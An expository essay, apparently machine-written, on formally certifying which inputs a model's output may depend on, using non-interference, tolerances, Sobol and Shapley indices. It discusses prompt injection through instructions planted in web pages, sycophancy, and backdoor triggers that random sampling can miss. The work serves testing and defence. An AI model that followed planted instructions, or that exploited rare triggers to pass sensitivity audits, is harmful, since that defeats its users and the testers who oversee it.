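# Certifying which inputs a model's decisions may and may not depend on

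## What a sensitivity requirement says

A sensitivity requirement specifies which inputs a model's output must, may and must not respond to, and by how much. People who build, regulate and test AI systems often set such requirements, though rarely under that name. For example, a bank's credit model should respond to an applicant's income but not their sex. A chatbot should answer a factual question from the evidence, regardless of which answer the user seems to want. An agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser) should follow its user's instructions, not instructions a stranger has written into a web page.

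Required inputs must affect the output, permitted inputs may affect it, and forbidden inputs must not. Many forbidden inputs are cues, which are text or features that point towards an answer without being valid evidence for it. A certificate is a result that guarantees a stated property, either for every input in a stated set or with a stated statistical confidence.

Researchers mostly approach such guarantees in three ways. Global sensitivity analysis divides the variation in a model's output among its inputs. Bounds on the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which outputs change with inputs, limit how far a change of input can move the output. Attribution methods score each input feature for its contribution to a single output. All three need a requirement precise enough that a calculation or an experiment could prove it false, and most everyday requirements are not that precise.

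### Demands that developers already make

The most familiar case is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks what 2 + 2 is and offers two answers. The wrapped prompt asks the same question, but the user first mentions liking answer A, which is wrong. The model should give the same answer to both prompts, and they train it to do so.

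OpenAI publishes its requirements for model behaviour in the Model Spec, which it describes as a target to train towards and evaluate against. Writing down a requirement does not ensure that a model meets it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to such documents, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the Model Spec prohibits. According to the study, OpenAI attributed this partly to an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI now has a test suite for measuring how well models follow the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

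For agents, the relevant passage of the Spec ranks instructions by their source. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), root rules in the Spec itself come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and weak defaults that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to them. OpenAI lists malicious instructions hidden in a website as one way a model could come to pursue the wrong goal.

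OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a replacement for that version on October 29, 2026. The new version regroups the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz also quotes a root-level rule that the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation, a training run or an evaluation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This rule amounts to a sensitivity requirement in which the signs of a test are the forbidden input and the model's care over side effects is the output.

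Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules are probably easier to turn into tests, because a rule often specifies both the input and the behaviour. A tester who starts from a virtue must first work out which inputs ought to matter.

Requirements on decisions about people are often more precise than those on sycophancy or hidden instructions, which are harder to specify because both the input and the output are text. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines individual fairness as giving the same classification to any two people who are identical except for a legally protected attribute, such as gender or race. It checks this on neural networks trained on four data sets, one of them for predicting credit risk. Here the forbidden input is a single entry in a table, and the output is a label.

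### A model as a function

A model is a function f that turns a list of inputs into an output. For a credit model, the inputs are numbers such as income and age, and the output is a score. For a language model, an input can be a number that describes the prompt, such as 1 if it contains a hint and 0 if it doesn't, and the output can be the probability that the model gives to answer A.

The partial derivative of f with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves by a tiny amount and all the others stay fixed. A model's Jacobian is the table of all these rates, with one row for each output and one column for each input. A partial derivative describes the function only around one point and can be quite different at another. It is also defined only for inputs that can change by tiny amounts, which excludes a hint that is either present or absent.

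An input distribution describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. A claim about averages or proportions is undefined without one, but a claim about every possible input doesn't depend on it.

Three small functions show how much these ideas can differ. Each has three inputs between 0 and 1: e, the strength of the evidence; c, the strength of a cue; and w, a feature of the wording. The inputs are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others, and uniform, so every value is equally likely. Evidence is required, the cue is forbidden and the wording is permitted.

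A = e + 0.1c

B = e + 500 max(0, c − 0.998)

C = e + 2(c − 1/2)(w − 1/2)

The expression max(0, c − 0.998) equals c − 0.998 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. In function A, the output rises slightly with the cue, at the same rate everywhere. In B, the cue has no effect until it reaches the top 0.2% of its range, where the output climbs steeply, much as it would if the model had a hidden trigger. In C, the cue's effect depends on the wording. A stronger cue raises the output when w is above 1/2 and lowers it when w is below.

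Suppose the evidence and wording stay the same and only the cue changes, from c to c′. In A, the output changes by 0.1(c′ − c), which is at most 0.1 because the cue can move by at most 1. In B, max(0, c − 0.998) ranges from 0 to 0.002 and is multiplied by 500, so the output can change by at most 1. This happens when the cue goes from any value up to 0.998 to the value 1. In C, the output changes by 2(c′ − c)(w − 1/2). Since c′ − c is at most 1 in size and w − 1/2 is at most 1/2, the largest change is again 1, reached when the cue goes from one end of its range to the other and the wording is at 0 or 1.

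A change of 1 is large on this scale because the evidence can change the output by at most 1. B gives the same output with no evidence and the cue at 1 as it does with full evidence and the cue at 0.

With the columns in the order e, c, w, the Jacobian of A is (1, 0.1, 0) at every point. For B it is (1, 0, 0) where the cue is below 0.998 and (1, 500, 0) above that. Someone who computed B's derivative with respect to the cue at a few hundred random points would quite likely get zero every time. For C the Jacobian is (1, 2(w − 1/2), 2(c − 1/2)), so the derivative with respect to the cue ranges from −1 to 1 and averages exactly zero.

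### Which inputs, and which changes to them

Attributes in a table are easy to sort into required, permitted and forbidden inputs, but text is harder to sort. When an agent reads a web page, OpenAI's rule must let some of the page affect what the agent does, or browsing would be pointless. If the user wants the cheapest flight, the prices on the page are required inputs, while a sentence on the same page telling the agent to book the most expensive flight is a forbidden input. Each piece of text therefore has to be classified by the role it plays. A statement such as "everything the browser returns is forbidden" could be checked, but it would be wrong. Some sentences are also both information and instruction, such as "This shop has moved, please order from the address below".

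Many requirements hold only under certain conditions. Text from a tool has no authority unless the user or another higher-ranking source has delegated authority to it, for example by asking the agent to follow the installation steps in a file. Signs of a test should not affect the model's decisions unless someone has explicitly said that the side effects are not real. A formal version has to account for these exceptions when defining the set of inputs the claim covers. Otherwise a tester will record a violation each time the model correctly follows a delegated instruction.

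Permitted inputs need their own category because much legitimate behaviour depends on them. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. The model doesn't have to swear, but a requirement that forbade its decisions from depending on the style the user asks for would rule out a reasonable response.

A protected attribute with two recorded values can change in only one way, but when it has more values, definitions differ on which changes count. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formalises counterfactual fairness with a fixed swap, a rule that pairs each value of the protected attribute with one partner and requires the decision to be the same for both. Non-interference requires that changing the forbidden inputs, with all others fixed, never changes the output. It is stricter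 because it compares every value with every other. For example, the function e + (c − 1/2)² passes the swap test when c is paired with 1 − c, because swapping them never changes the output. It violates non-interference, however, because moving the cue c from 1/2 to 0 raises the output by 1/4.

Prompts can be changed in an enormous number of ways, so the tester has to say which changes the claim covers. In one example from Irpan and colleagues, the hint is a remark that a maths expert usually picks answer (B). A claim tested only on that remark covers only that remark. Extending it to every way a user might reveal a preference requires either a proof or an argument that the tested hints are representative. Keeping the rest of the prompt the same can also be difficult. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the relevant pairs as prompts that are semantically equivalent but differ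 in the preference the user reveals, and a person or another model has to judge that equivalence.

Even in a table, changing one entry alone can create a case that never occurs in life, because real inputs are often correlated.

### Which output, and how much it may move

Write r for the required inputs, p for the permitted ones and q for the forbidden ones, so that the output is f(r, p, q). Exact non-interference is then

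f(r, p, q) = f(r, p, q′) for all r, p, q and q′.

The idea comes from computer security, where the forbidden input is a secret that a program's visible output must not reveal. Wurm applies it to neural networks by dividing the inputs into public and secret parts and requiring equal outputs whenever two inputs have the same public part. Because this requirement compares pairs, no single output can violate it. Pres and colleagues argue for this reason that checking answers one at a time misses sycophancy, since each answer may look sensible on its own and the fault shows only when the two are compared.

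For a trained model, though, equality is nearly always too much to ask. Wurm calls exact non-interference the wrong specification here. If the secret correlates with anything at all in the training data, the network will pick up some trace of it and fail, typically by a margin far too small to matter. What people usually want is that the output should not depend appreciably on the forbidden input. That means choosing a tolerance, the largest change in output that a forbidden input is allowed to cause:

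|f(r, p, q) − f(r, p, q′)| ≤ τ for all r, p, q and q′.

Exact non-interference is the case τ = 0, and functions A, B and C all fail it. With τ = 0.1, only A passes. With τ = 1, all three pass, although a tolerance that large would hardly be worth certifying.

A tolerance can also grow with the size of the edit. The change in output must then be at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The smallest L for which this holds over a region is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change in that region. Wurm points out that Dwork and co-authors' well-known notion of individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar outputs, has exactly this form.

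The number τ has a meaning only for a particular output. Suppose a bank uses function A and approves every applicant whose score exceeds 0.5. The cue can move the score by no more than 0.1, which sounds harmless. But an applicant whose evidence lies between 0.4 and 0.5 is refused when the cue is 0 and approved when it is 1, and a tenth of all applicants are in that position. If the decision is what matters, the requirement should be about the decision. Let d be the rule that turns a score into a decision:

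d(f(r, p, q)) = d(f(r, p, q′)) for all r, p, q and q′.

Kim and colleagues use this form. It needs no tolerance, since a decision either changes or does not. But it is not always stricter than the requirement on scores, because a model can pass it while its scores move a good deal, provided they never cross the threshold. Those movements may matter if the bank also uses the scores to set interest rates.

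Language models add a complication because they usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model chooses answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, with or without the user's hint. The hint has no effect, but if a tester draws one answer from each prompt, the two will differ 48% of the time. Pres and colleagues score a pair of responses 0 if it is consistent and −1 if it is not, then average over the model's random choices, so their measure is minus the probability of an inconsistent pair. Here it would be −0.48, even though the model meets the requirement perfectly. Comparing the probability of A with and without the hint avoids the problem, but requires access to the probabilities or many repeated draws.

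The opposite mistake is to look only at the prompt that contains the hint. Irpan and colleagues insert a suggested wrong answer into multiple-choice questions and count how often the model picks it. Some of those picks are ordinary errors. If right answers and suggestions fall evenly across four options, a model that always chose the first option would pick the suggested answer about a quarter of the time, even though the hint played no part. The researchers ran into this difficulty when they overwrote the internal state of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, so that its later computations received much the same input from the hinted question as from the clean one. The model still picked the suggested answer in 14% of cases, which they attribute to factual errors or to the hint reaching the model later, while it was writing its response.

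### Every input, an average or a proportion

The formulas so far cover every combination of inputs, so a single exception refutes them. This is the right standard when an adversary chooses the input, as with instructions planted in a web page, because the adversary will look for the exception. It is also the hardest standard to prove, and for large models a proof may be infeasible.

A weaker claim limits the average change, written E for expected value:

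E |f(r, p, q) − f(r, p, q′)| ≤ τ.

Another limits the proportion of cases in which the change exceeds the tolerance:

P( |f(r, p, q) − f(r, p, q′)| > τ ) ≤ ε.

Both refer to an input distribution. For the three functions, we draw e and w at random, draw two cue values independently, and compare the two outputs.

| Function | Largest change the cue can cause | Average change between two random cue values | Share of random pairs with a change above 0.1 |
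|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.002 | 0.36% |
| C | 1 | 0.167 | 53% |

A is the best of the three when judged by the largest change, and B and C are equally bad. B has the best average by a wide margin. Both columns are correct. A fault that affects one pair in 280 might be tolerable if nobody is trying to exploit the model, but the average is irrelevant if somebody can set the cue to 1 at will.

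A proportion can be proved or estimated from a sample. Kim and colleagues prove theirs, and illustrate the method with a toy network for hiring. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, a gender recorded as 0 or 1, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. The network accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same record, so it is not fair to everyone. But their method proves that gender never changes the decision when the interview score is 4 or 5, which covers 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. A further step proves the same for the 6 pairs with a score of 3. At that point the guarantee covers at least 60% of pairs, with no statistical uncertainty. This percentage gives equal weight to every possible pair, so if most real applicants had low interview scores, the guarantee would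 cover a smaller share of real people.

The other approach is to test randomly chosen pairs. If a share s of all pairs violates the requirement, then n independent random pairs will all pass with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For function B and a tolerance of 0.1, s is 0.0036, so a tester who tries 100 pairs will see no violation about 70% of the time. This tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of pairs violate the requirement, because if 3% did, all 100 pairs would still pass about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a violation. The conclusion applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the pairs, which may differ from the one that users produce, and especially from the one that attackers produce.

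### Why a requirement needs both sides

A model that always outputs 1/2 satisfies non-interference for every input with zero tolerance, because no cue can change its output. It is never sycophantic, it treats the sexes identically, and it never follows instructions from a web page. But its output also doesn't depend on the evidence or on anything the user asks. This model meets any requirement that lists only forbidden inputs, and ranks above every useful model.

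This matters in practice because some standard checks come close to requiring a constant classifier. Kim and colleagues discuss robustness verifiers, which are programs for proving that a classification stays the same when an input changes by less than some small distance. Using such a program to check fairness would mean making the distance large enough to cover a change of gender, but a distance that large also covers changes to all the other attributes. The program would then have to prove that everybody gets the same decision. A classifier that passed would be, in their words, "practically useless", because its decisions couldn't depend on the inputs that ought to matter.

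It is less obvious how to write the required side. A natural candidate is monotonicity: if the evidence gets stronger, the output should not fall. Wurm notes that regulators impose conditions of this kind in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The constant model passes this as well, since an output that never moves never falls. To exclude it one has to ask for a minimum response. If r′ is stronger evidence than r by some stated amount, then

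f(r′, p, q) − f(r, p, q) ≥ m for all p and q,

where m is greater than zero. Functions A, B and C all meet such a condition easily, because in each of them a rise in e produces an equal rise in the output. The condition on the cue is what separates them.

For text, "stronger evidence" may have no obvious scale, and Pres and colleagues offer a more flexible form. They call a model invariant if an edit g to the input leaves the output unchanged, f(g(x)) = f(x), and equivariant if the edit produces the change g′ in the output that should follow from it, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). The model should be invariant to edits of forbidden inputs and equivariant to edits of required ones. In their example, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. It should then mark as false the statement that the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period, because the two contradict each other,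 so a model that answers "true" to everything fails.

An equivariant model can still be wrong. If a model answered "false" to every truth and "true" to every falsehood, contradictory statements would get contradictory answers, as the rule requires. Accuracy therefore has to be a separate requirement. When Pres and colleagues turn their conditions into a training objective, they keep an ordinary term that compares the model with correct data or rewards, expressly to prevent trivial solutions. Irpan and colleagues also include accuracy when they choose between trained models. They take the harmonic mean of resistance to suggested answers and accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. This average is low whenever either number is low. The model that always picks the first of four options would avoid the suggested answer about 75% of the time and be right about 25% of the time, for a harmonic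 mean of 0.375. A model that managed 80% on both would get 0.8.

The minimum response must also hold at every value of the forbidden input, not just on average, because of backdoors. In the standard construction, as Wurm describes it, an attacker trains an image classifier so that a small patch of fixed pixels forces one particular class, whatever the rest of the image shows. While the patch is present, the required inputs have no effect. A function that equals the evidence e when the cue is at most 0.998, and 1 when the cue is higher, behaves the same way, yet its response to the evidence, averaged over all inputs, is 99.8% of what it should be.

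## Dividing a model's output variance among its inputs

Global sensitivity analysis treats a model's inputs as random and measures how much of the output's variation comes from each one. Engineers and scientists mostly use it on computer simulations, to find which uncertain inputs matter. It also suits sensitivity requirements, because it covers the whole input distribution and testers can run the model without looking inside it. The standard measure of variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Ideally, a forbidden input contributes none of the output's variance.

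### Main effects and interactions

Write f₀ for the average output. The main effect of the cue is the amount by which the average output shifts when the cue stays at a given value:

f_c = E[f | c] − f₀

Here E[f | c] is the average over the evidence and the wording with the cue held at c. The interaction between cue and wording is what remains when both stay at given values and their main effects have been subtracted:

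f_cw = E[f | c, w] − f_c − f_w − f₀

Doing the same for every group of inputs produces pieces that add up to f exactly. In function C, the average output is 1/2 and the main effect of the evidence is e − 1/2. The cue has no main effect, because the term 2(c − 1/2)(w − 1/2) averages to zero over the wording for every value of c. The whole term is therefore an interaction between the cue and the wording. Functions A and B have main effects but no interactions.

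When the inputs are independent, the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to Var(f), the variance of the output. *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis* (Mazo and Tournier, 2024) starts from this result, the Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition. In C, the evidence contributes 1/12 and the interaction 1/36, for a total of 1/9. When the inputs are correlated, the pieces can be correlated too, and some of the variance then cannot be attributed to any particular input.

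The first-order Sobol index of the cue is the share of the variance due to its main effect:

S = Var(E[f | c]) / Var(f)

The total Sobol index, T, also counts every interaction that involves the cue. It is equal to

T = E[Var(f | e, w)] / Var(f)

The numerator of the cue's total index is the variance of the output as the cue varies with the evidence and wording held fixed, averaged over all values of the evidence and wording. In C, the cue has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of (1/36)/(1/9) = 0.25. The wording's total index is also 0.25, because both total indices include the whole interaction between the cue and the wording. As a result, the total indices of the three inputs add up to 1.25.

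### What an index of zero proves

If the cue's total index is exactly zero, the average variance in the numerator is zero. A variance is never negative, so the variance must be zero for almost every combination of evidence and wording. The output then stays the same as the cue varies, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Apart from that exception, this is non-interference with zero tolerance.

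The exception can matter. If a function equals e, plus 1 when the cue is exactly 0.5, the cue's total index is zero, but an attacker who knows about the exception can set the cue to 0.5 to change the output. A total index of zero rules out such exceptions if the function is continuous and every region of the input space has positive probability, because a difference at one point would then extend to nearby points and contribute to the variance. It also rules them out if the inputs have finitely many values and every combination of them can occur.

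A first-order index of zero proves much less, as function C shows. The same thing happens in the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three inputs:

sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

*Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (Gamboa, Janon and colleagues, 2013) gives first-order indices of 0.3139, 0.4424 and 0 for these inputs. The remaining 24% of the variance comes from an interaction between x₁ and x₃. The paper's test of whether an index is zero wrongly rejected zero for x₃ only about 5% of the time, as intended, even with a sample of 10. So if x₃ were a forbidden input, a sound test of its first-order index would usually pass a model in which x₃ helps produce about a quarter of the variance.

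Protected attributes can combine in this way too. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, consider an output equal to the product of two protected attributes. If both take the values −1 and 1 equally often, each has a first-order index of zero, although together they determine the output. Each has a total index of 1.

### What a small index proves

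| Function | First-order index of the cue | Total index of the cue | Largest change the cue can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.0079 | 0.0079 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

B scores below A, although its cue can change the output ten times as much, because the index averages the rare large changes with all the cases where the output doesn't change. With a limit of 0.008 on the total index, A would fail and B would pass.

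The cue's total index T gives a bound on how often changing the cue moves the output by more than a tolerance τ, but the bound is weak. If a fresh random value replaces the cue while everything else stays the same, the expected squared change in the output is 2T Var(f). By Markov's inequality, the probability of a change larger than τ is then at most 2T Var(f)/τ². For a tolerance of 0.1, this bound is 17% for A and 13% for B, while the true rates are 0 and 0.36%. For C the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

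Because an index is a share, it also depends on how much variance the other inputs contribute. If A were 10e + 0.1c instead of e + 0.1c, the cue would move the output as much as before, but its index would fall from 0.0099 to 0.0001. To check a requirement with a fixed tolerance, we therefore need the variance itself, T Var(f), not just the index.

The index also depends on the choice of output. Suppose again that a bank uses function A and approves applicants who score above 0.5. If the output is the decision, coded as 0 or 1, instead of the score, the cue's total index rises from 0.0099 to 0.067. The index is easier to interpret here, because the expected squared change in a yes-or-no decision is the probability that the decision flips. Replacing the cue with a fresh random draw changes the decision for 3.3% of applicants.

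Indices can show that the output responds to a required input, but not whether it responds in the right direction. The evidence e has a total index of 0.99 in A and B and 0.75 in C. Replacing e with 1 − e would leave every index the same, but the model would then respond in the wrong direction.

### Estimating a total index

For most models nobody can work out these averages by hand, so testers estimate them from a sample. Jansen's formula makes this simple. Let x be a random input, and let x′ be the same input with a fresh, independent draw of the cue. Then

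T = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2 Var(f))

The 2 appears because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

The tester draws two matrices of random inputs, each with N rows and one column per input, then copies the first matrix and replaces the copy's cue column with the cue column of the second. The tester runs the model on every row of the first matrix and of the copy, squares the difference between the two outputs for each row, averages the squares, and divides the average by twice the variance of the outputs.

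For example, suppose a row of the first matrix has e = 0.6, c = 0.2 and w = 0.9, and the same row of the second matrix has c = 0.7. Function C gives 0.36 for the original row and 0.76 after the swap. The difference is 0.4, and half its square is 0.08. Over many rows, the average of these halved squares approaches 1/36, and dividing by the variance of 1/9 gives 0.25.

*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tests eight of the many estimators on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's was among the best at both ranking the inputs and approximating the true indices. Several others often got the ranking badly wrong, sometimes because they produced impossible values below 0 or above 1. Jansen's estimate can't fall below 0 because it is an average of squares.

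Computing the first-order and total indices of all d inputs takes N(d + 2) runs of the model. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, note that N often has to be about 10,000, and that a neural network with 10,000 uncertain inputs would need at least ten million runs even if N were only 1,000. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used 65,536 sample points for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight patient measurements. They judged the method practically impossible for the larger convolutional networks that classify images.

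Checking a single requirement takes far fewer model runs than computing every index. A tester can swap the columns of all the forbidden inputs at once, which takes only 2N runs however many other inputs there are. This gives the total index of the forbidden inputs as a group, including their interactions with each other. For a language model, deciding what the columns should be is harder, and the next section covers this problem.

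### Telling a small index from zero

Each row contributes an independent squared difference, so the average is roughly normal for large N and the tester can compute a confidence interval for it. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many rows. With 10,000 rows, the 95% interval is about 0.0099 ± 0.0003 for A and 0.0079 ± 0.0033 for B. B's interval is about ten times as wide because its estimate depends on the few rows in which the cue exceeds 0.998.

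If a model is deterministic and never uses an input, Jansen's estimate for that input is exactly zero at any sample size, because the swap doesn't change any output. A single row whose output changes therefore refutes non-interference. An estimate of zero proves much less, because the sample can miss the rows where the input matters. With 500 rows, there is a 13% chance that B's cue never exceeds 0.998 in either matrix. The estimate and its estimated error are then both zero, so the usual confidence interval contains only zero, even though the true index is 0.0079.

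The probability that n random draws of the cue include at least one above 0.998 is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 1,497. Each row uses two draws, so this takes about 750 rows. A trigger a thousand times rarer would take about a thousand times as many rows. A tester who doesn't know about the trigger can't tell from an estimate of zero whether the sample was large enough.

Randomness in the output causes the opposite error, a positive estimate for an input that the model never uses. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, point out this problem for noisy data in general. For a language model, the remedy is to use its probabilities as the output, as in the comparison of hinted and clean prompts.

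Noise can also make an effect look real when the data don't support it. Mazo and Tournier analysed a model of how cells decide between survival and two kinds of death, with 12 inputs and about four million simulations. One interaction had the fourth-highest estimated index of all for two of the three outcomes, but neither estimate was significantly different from zero.

Portone and colleagues face the same difficulty with very large networks, where they estimate first-order indices from existing runs. They sort the runs into bins by the value of one input and compare the variance within the bins with the overall variance. Extra inputs require no extra runs, but the estimates can be negative, and across thousands of inputs they can add up to far more than 1. They therefore treat the negative estimates as a sample of pure noise, compute its standard deviation, and discard every index below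 four times that number. This is sensible for finding the most important inputs. Certifying that a model doesn't depend on a forbidden input, however, requires evidence that the input has no effect, and an effect too small to detect may still be there.

A certificate needs an upper limit on the index instead, preferably one that holds for the actual sample size rather than only as N grows. Gamboa and colleagues derive such limits for what they call "conservative certification". Hoeffding's inequality is a simple example of how conservative these limits can be. Suppose the tester of function B knows the variance of the output and that the output always lies between 0 and 2. With 10,000 rows and 95% confidence, the inequality adds 0.29 to the estimated index. The tester could therefore certify only that the cue accounts for less than about 30% of the variance, when it actually accounts for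 0.8%. With a million rows, the inequality adds 0.03.

As with tests on random pairs, these limits hold only for the input distribution that produced the sample. If the cue in B were uniform between 0.99 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, its total index would be 0.40. The same change would reduce the index in A to about one in a million. A variance share is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an adversary who can choose the cue.

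### Correlated inputs and proxies

Real inputs are usually correlated, and non-interference doesn't address the problem this creates. A credit model's inputs might exclude an applicant's sex but include occupation, which is correlated with sex. Changing the recorded sex would then have no effect on the score, but men and women would get different scores on average. Bénesse and colleagues call this a "bouncing effect", because the attribute reaches the output through another input.

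The first-order index, Var(E[f | s])/Var(f), measures how much the model's average output differs between values of the protected attribute s, whether the model uses s directly or uses inputs correlated with it. If this index is zero for a yes-or-no decision, every group has the same approval rate, a condition known as statistical parity. The total index measures only direct influence, which is how much the output varies with s when all the other inputs are held fixed. For example, suppose the output is twice an input X that has a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. The attribute's first-order index is then 0.25 and its total index is 0. If the inputs were independent, the total index would be at least as large as the first-order index.

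They also studied a classifier trained on the Adult data set, which records 14 attributes of 48,842 people and whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. They used a related index that compares whole distributions of outputs rather than variances. For sex, the index that includes correlations differed clearly from the one that excludes them. They concluded that removing sex from the inputs would not be enough to make the predictions fair.

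When inputs are correlated, a total index of zero shows only that the other inputs are enough to predict the output on data like these. The model's formula may still use the input. Suppose the model computes e + c, and the data include another input h that always equals c. Once h is known, c can't vary, so the total index of c is zero. But changing c while leaving h alone could move the output by as much as 1. Cho and Joseph give a similar example, in which an output is the sum of two perfectly correlated inputs and both have a total index of zero.

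A tester can restore the stronger meaning by drawing the forbidden input independently of the other inputs, even if they are correlated in the real population. This is legitimate because non-interference is a claim about the function, not the population. However, the sample will include impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model may behave erratically on these cases, and that behaviour will affect the index.

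### Shapley effects

Shapley effects are an alternative that still divides the whole variance when inputs are correlated. They adapt a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. If we learn the inputs' values one at a time in some order, each input gets credit for the additional output variance its value explains. An input's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders, divided by the total variance.

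These shares are never negative and always add up to 1. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) contrasts them with an earlier extension of the decomposition to correlated inputs, which can give an input negative importance. When inputs are independent, an interaction is split equally among the inputs involved, so a Shapley effect is zero exactly when the total index is zero. In function C, the cue and the wording each get 0.125 and the evidence gets 0.75.

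But when inputs are correlated, an input can have a positive Shapley effect even if the model never uses it. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, take a model whose output is x₁, with a second input, x₂, that it doesn't use. Both inputs are normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The unused input explains a share ρ² of the variance if it comes first, but adds nothing if it comes after x₁, which already explains all the variance. Averaging the two orders gives x₂ a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, or 0.32 when ρ is 0.8.

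An unused input can also get a share of the variance when the output is a decision. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) divides the variance in whether an output crosses a threshold, and an unused input's share grows as its correlation with a used input gets stronger.

Whether this is a fault depends on the requirement. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, consider it a fault because they want to identify inputs that the model doesn't use. Proportional marginal effects also average over orders, but weight them unequally, so that an input which adds nothing once the others are known gets zero. Cho and Joseph compare the two measures on the output x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The Shapley effect of x₃ is 0.20, and its proportional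 marginal effect is 0.0000005. The proportional marginal effect fits better if the bank's rule is that the model must not use sex directly, but it would hide a violation if the rule is that scores must not differ between the sexes through any proxy.

A low Shapley effect is not reliable evidence that a model does not use an input. If an output depends on two inputs and the data contain many perfect copies of them, every input gets the same share, which tends to zero as the number of copies grows. A forbidden input that the model uses could therefore get a share of only 1% because the rest is split among 99 redundant columns. The effect can even be zero. If the model computes e + c − h and h always equals c in the data, c explains none of the output's variance, whatever order the inputs are added in, but changing c alone still changes the output.

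Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate the variation an input introduces from the variation it inherits from other inputs. If sex influences occupation and occupation influences the score, their method attributes to sex the variation it causes through occupation, and attributes only the rest to occupation. This comes close to what a rule against proxies requires. But the method depends on a correct diagram of which inputs cause which, with no unmeasured common causes, which is a demanding assumption for data about people.

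### Sensitivity without a distribution

Interval-based sensitivity analysis avoids the choice of distribution altogether. The tester specifies only a range for each input. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Forward Sweep Interval Sensitivity in Neural Network Functional Approximation*, divide the range of one input into narrow strips and leave the others at full width. For each strip, they compute an interval that contains every possible output. With strips of equal width, the index is

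1 − (average width of the output interval over the strips) / (width of the output interval for the full range)

If the output range narrows a lot once the input is nearly fixed, the index is high.

For function A, the output runs from 0 to 1.1, and fixing the cue narrows this range to a width of 1. As the strips become narrower, the cue's index approaches 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.09. For B, the full width is 2 and the width at a fixed cue is 1, so the index approaches 0.5. For C, it approaches 0.25. B now has the highest score rather than the lowest, and would keep that score however rare the trigger was, because the method covers the whole range instead of sampling from it.

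Ochnio and de Angelis applied the method to the weights of a small neural network, rather than its inputs, to see whether any weights were superfluous. An output can depend on an input whose index is zero, although they write that a zero index means there is no functional dependence. One example is an output equal to the distance from c + w to the nearest whole number, where c is the cue and w is the wording. At any fixed value of the cue, the output ranges from 0 to 1/2 as the wording varies, so the cue's index is zero. But with the wording held at 0, changing the cue from 0 to 1/2 changes the output from 0 to 1/2. The index doesn't reflect this change because the method compares ranges of outputs, whereas non-interference compares outputs at the same values of the other inputs.

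The index can also be positive for an input that has no effect. Basic interval arithmetic treats repeated appearances of an input as unrelated, so it gives c − c a range from −1 to 1 instead of 0. For a model written as e + c − c, which always equals e, the computed index of the cue c approaches 0.67. Neural networks are prone to this error because each input usually feeds many units whose outputs later layers add and subtract.

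## Variance shares of prompt features and internal parts in language models

To compute variance shares for a language model, a tester must first define the inputs, because a prompt is not a list of independent numbers. Testers usually choose a few prompt features they can control, such as the phrasing of the instruction, the order of the answer options, the language, and any persona the prompt assigns to the model. Each feature becomes a factor with a short list of possible values, or levels. The tester builds prompts from combinations of levels, records a number for each prompt, and divides the variance of that number among the factors. The tester can make the factors independent by choosing the combinations appropriately, which avoids the problems that correlated inputs cause.

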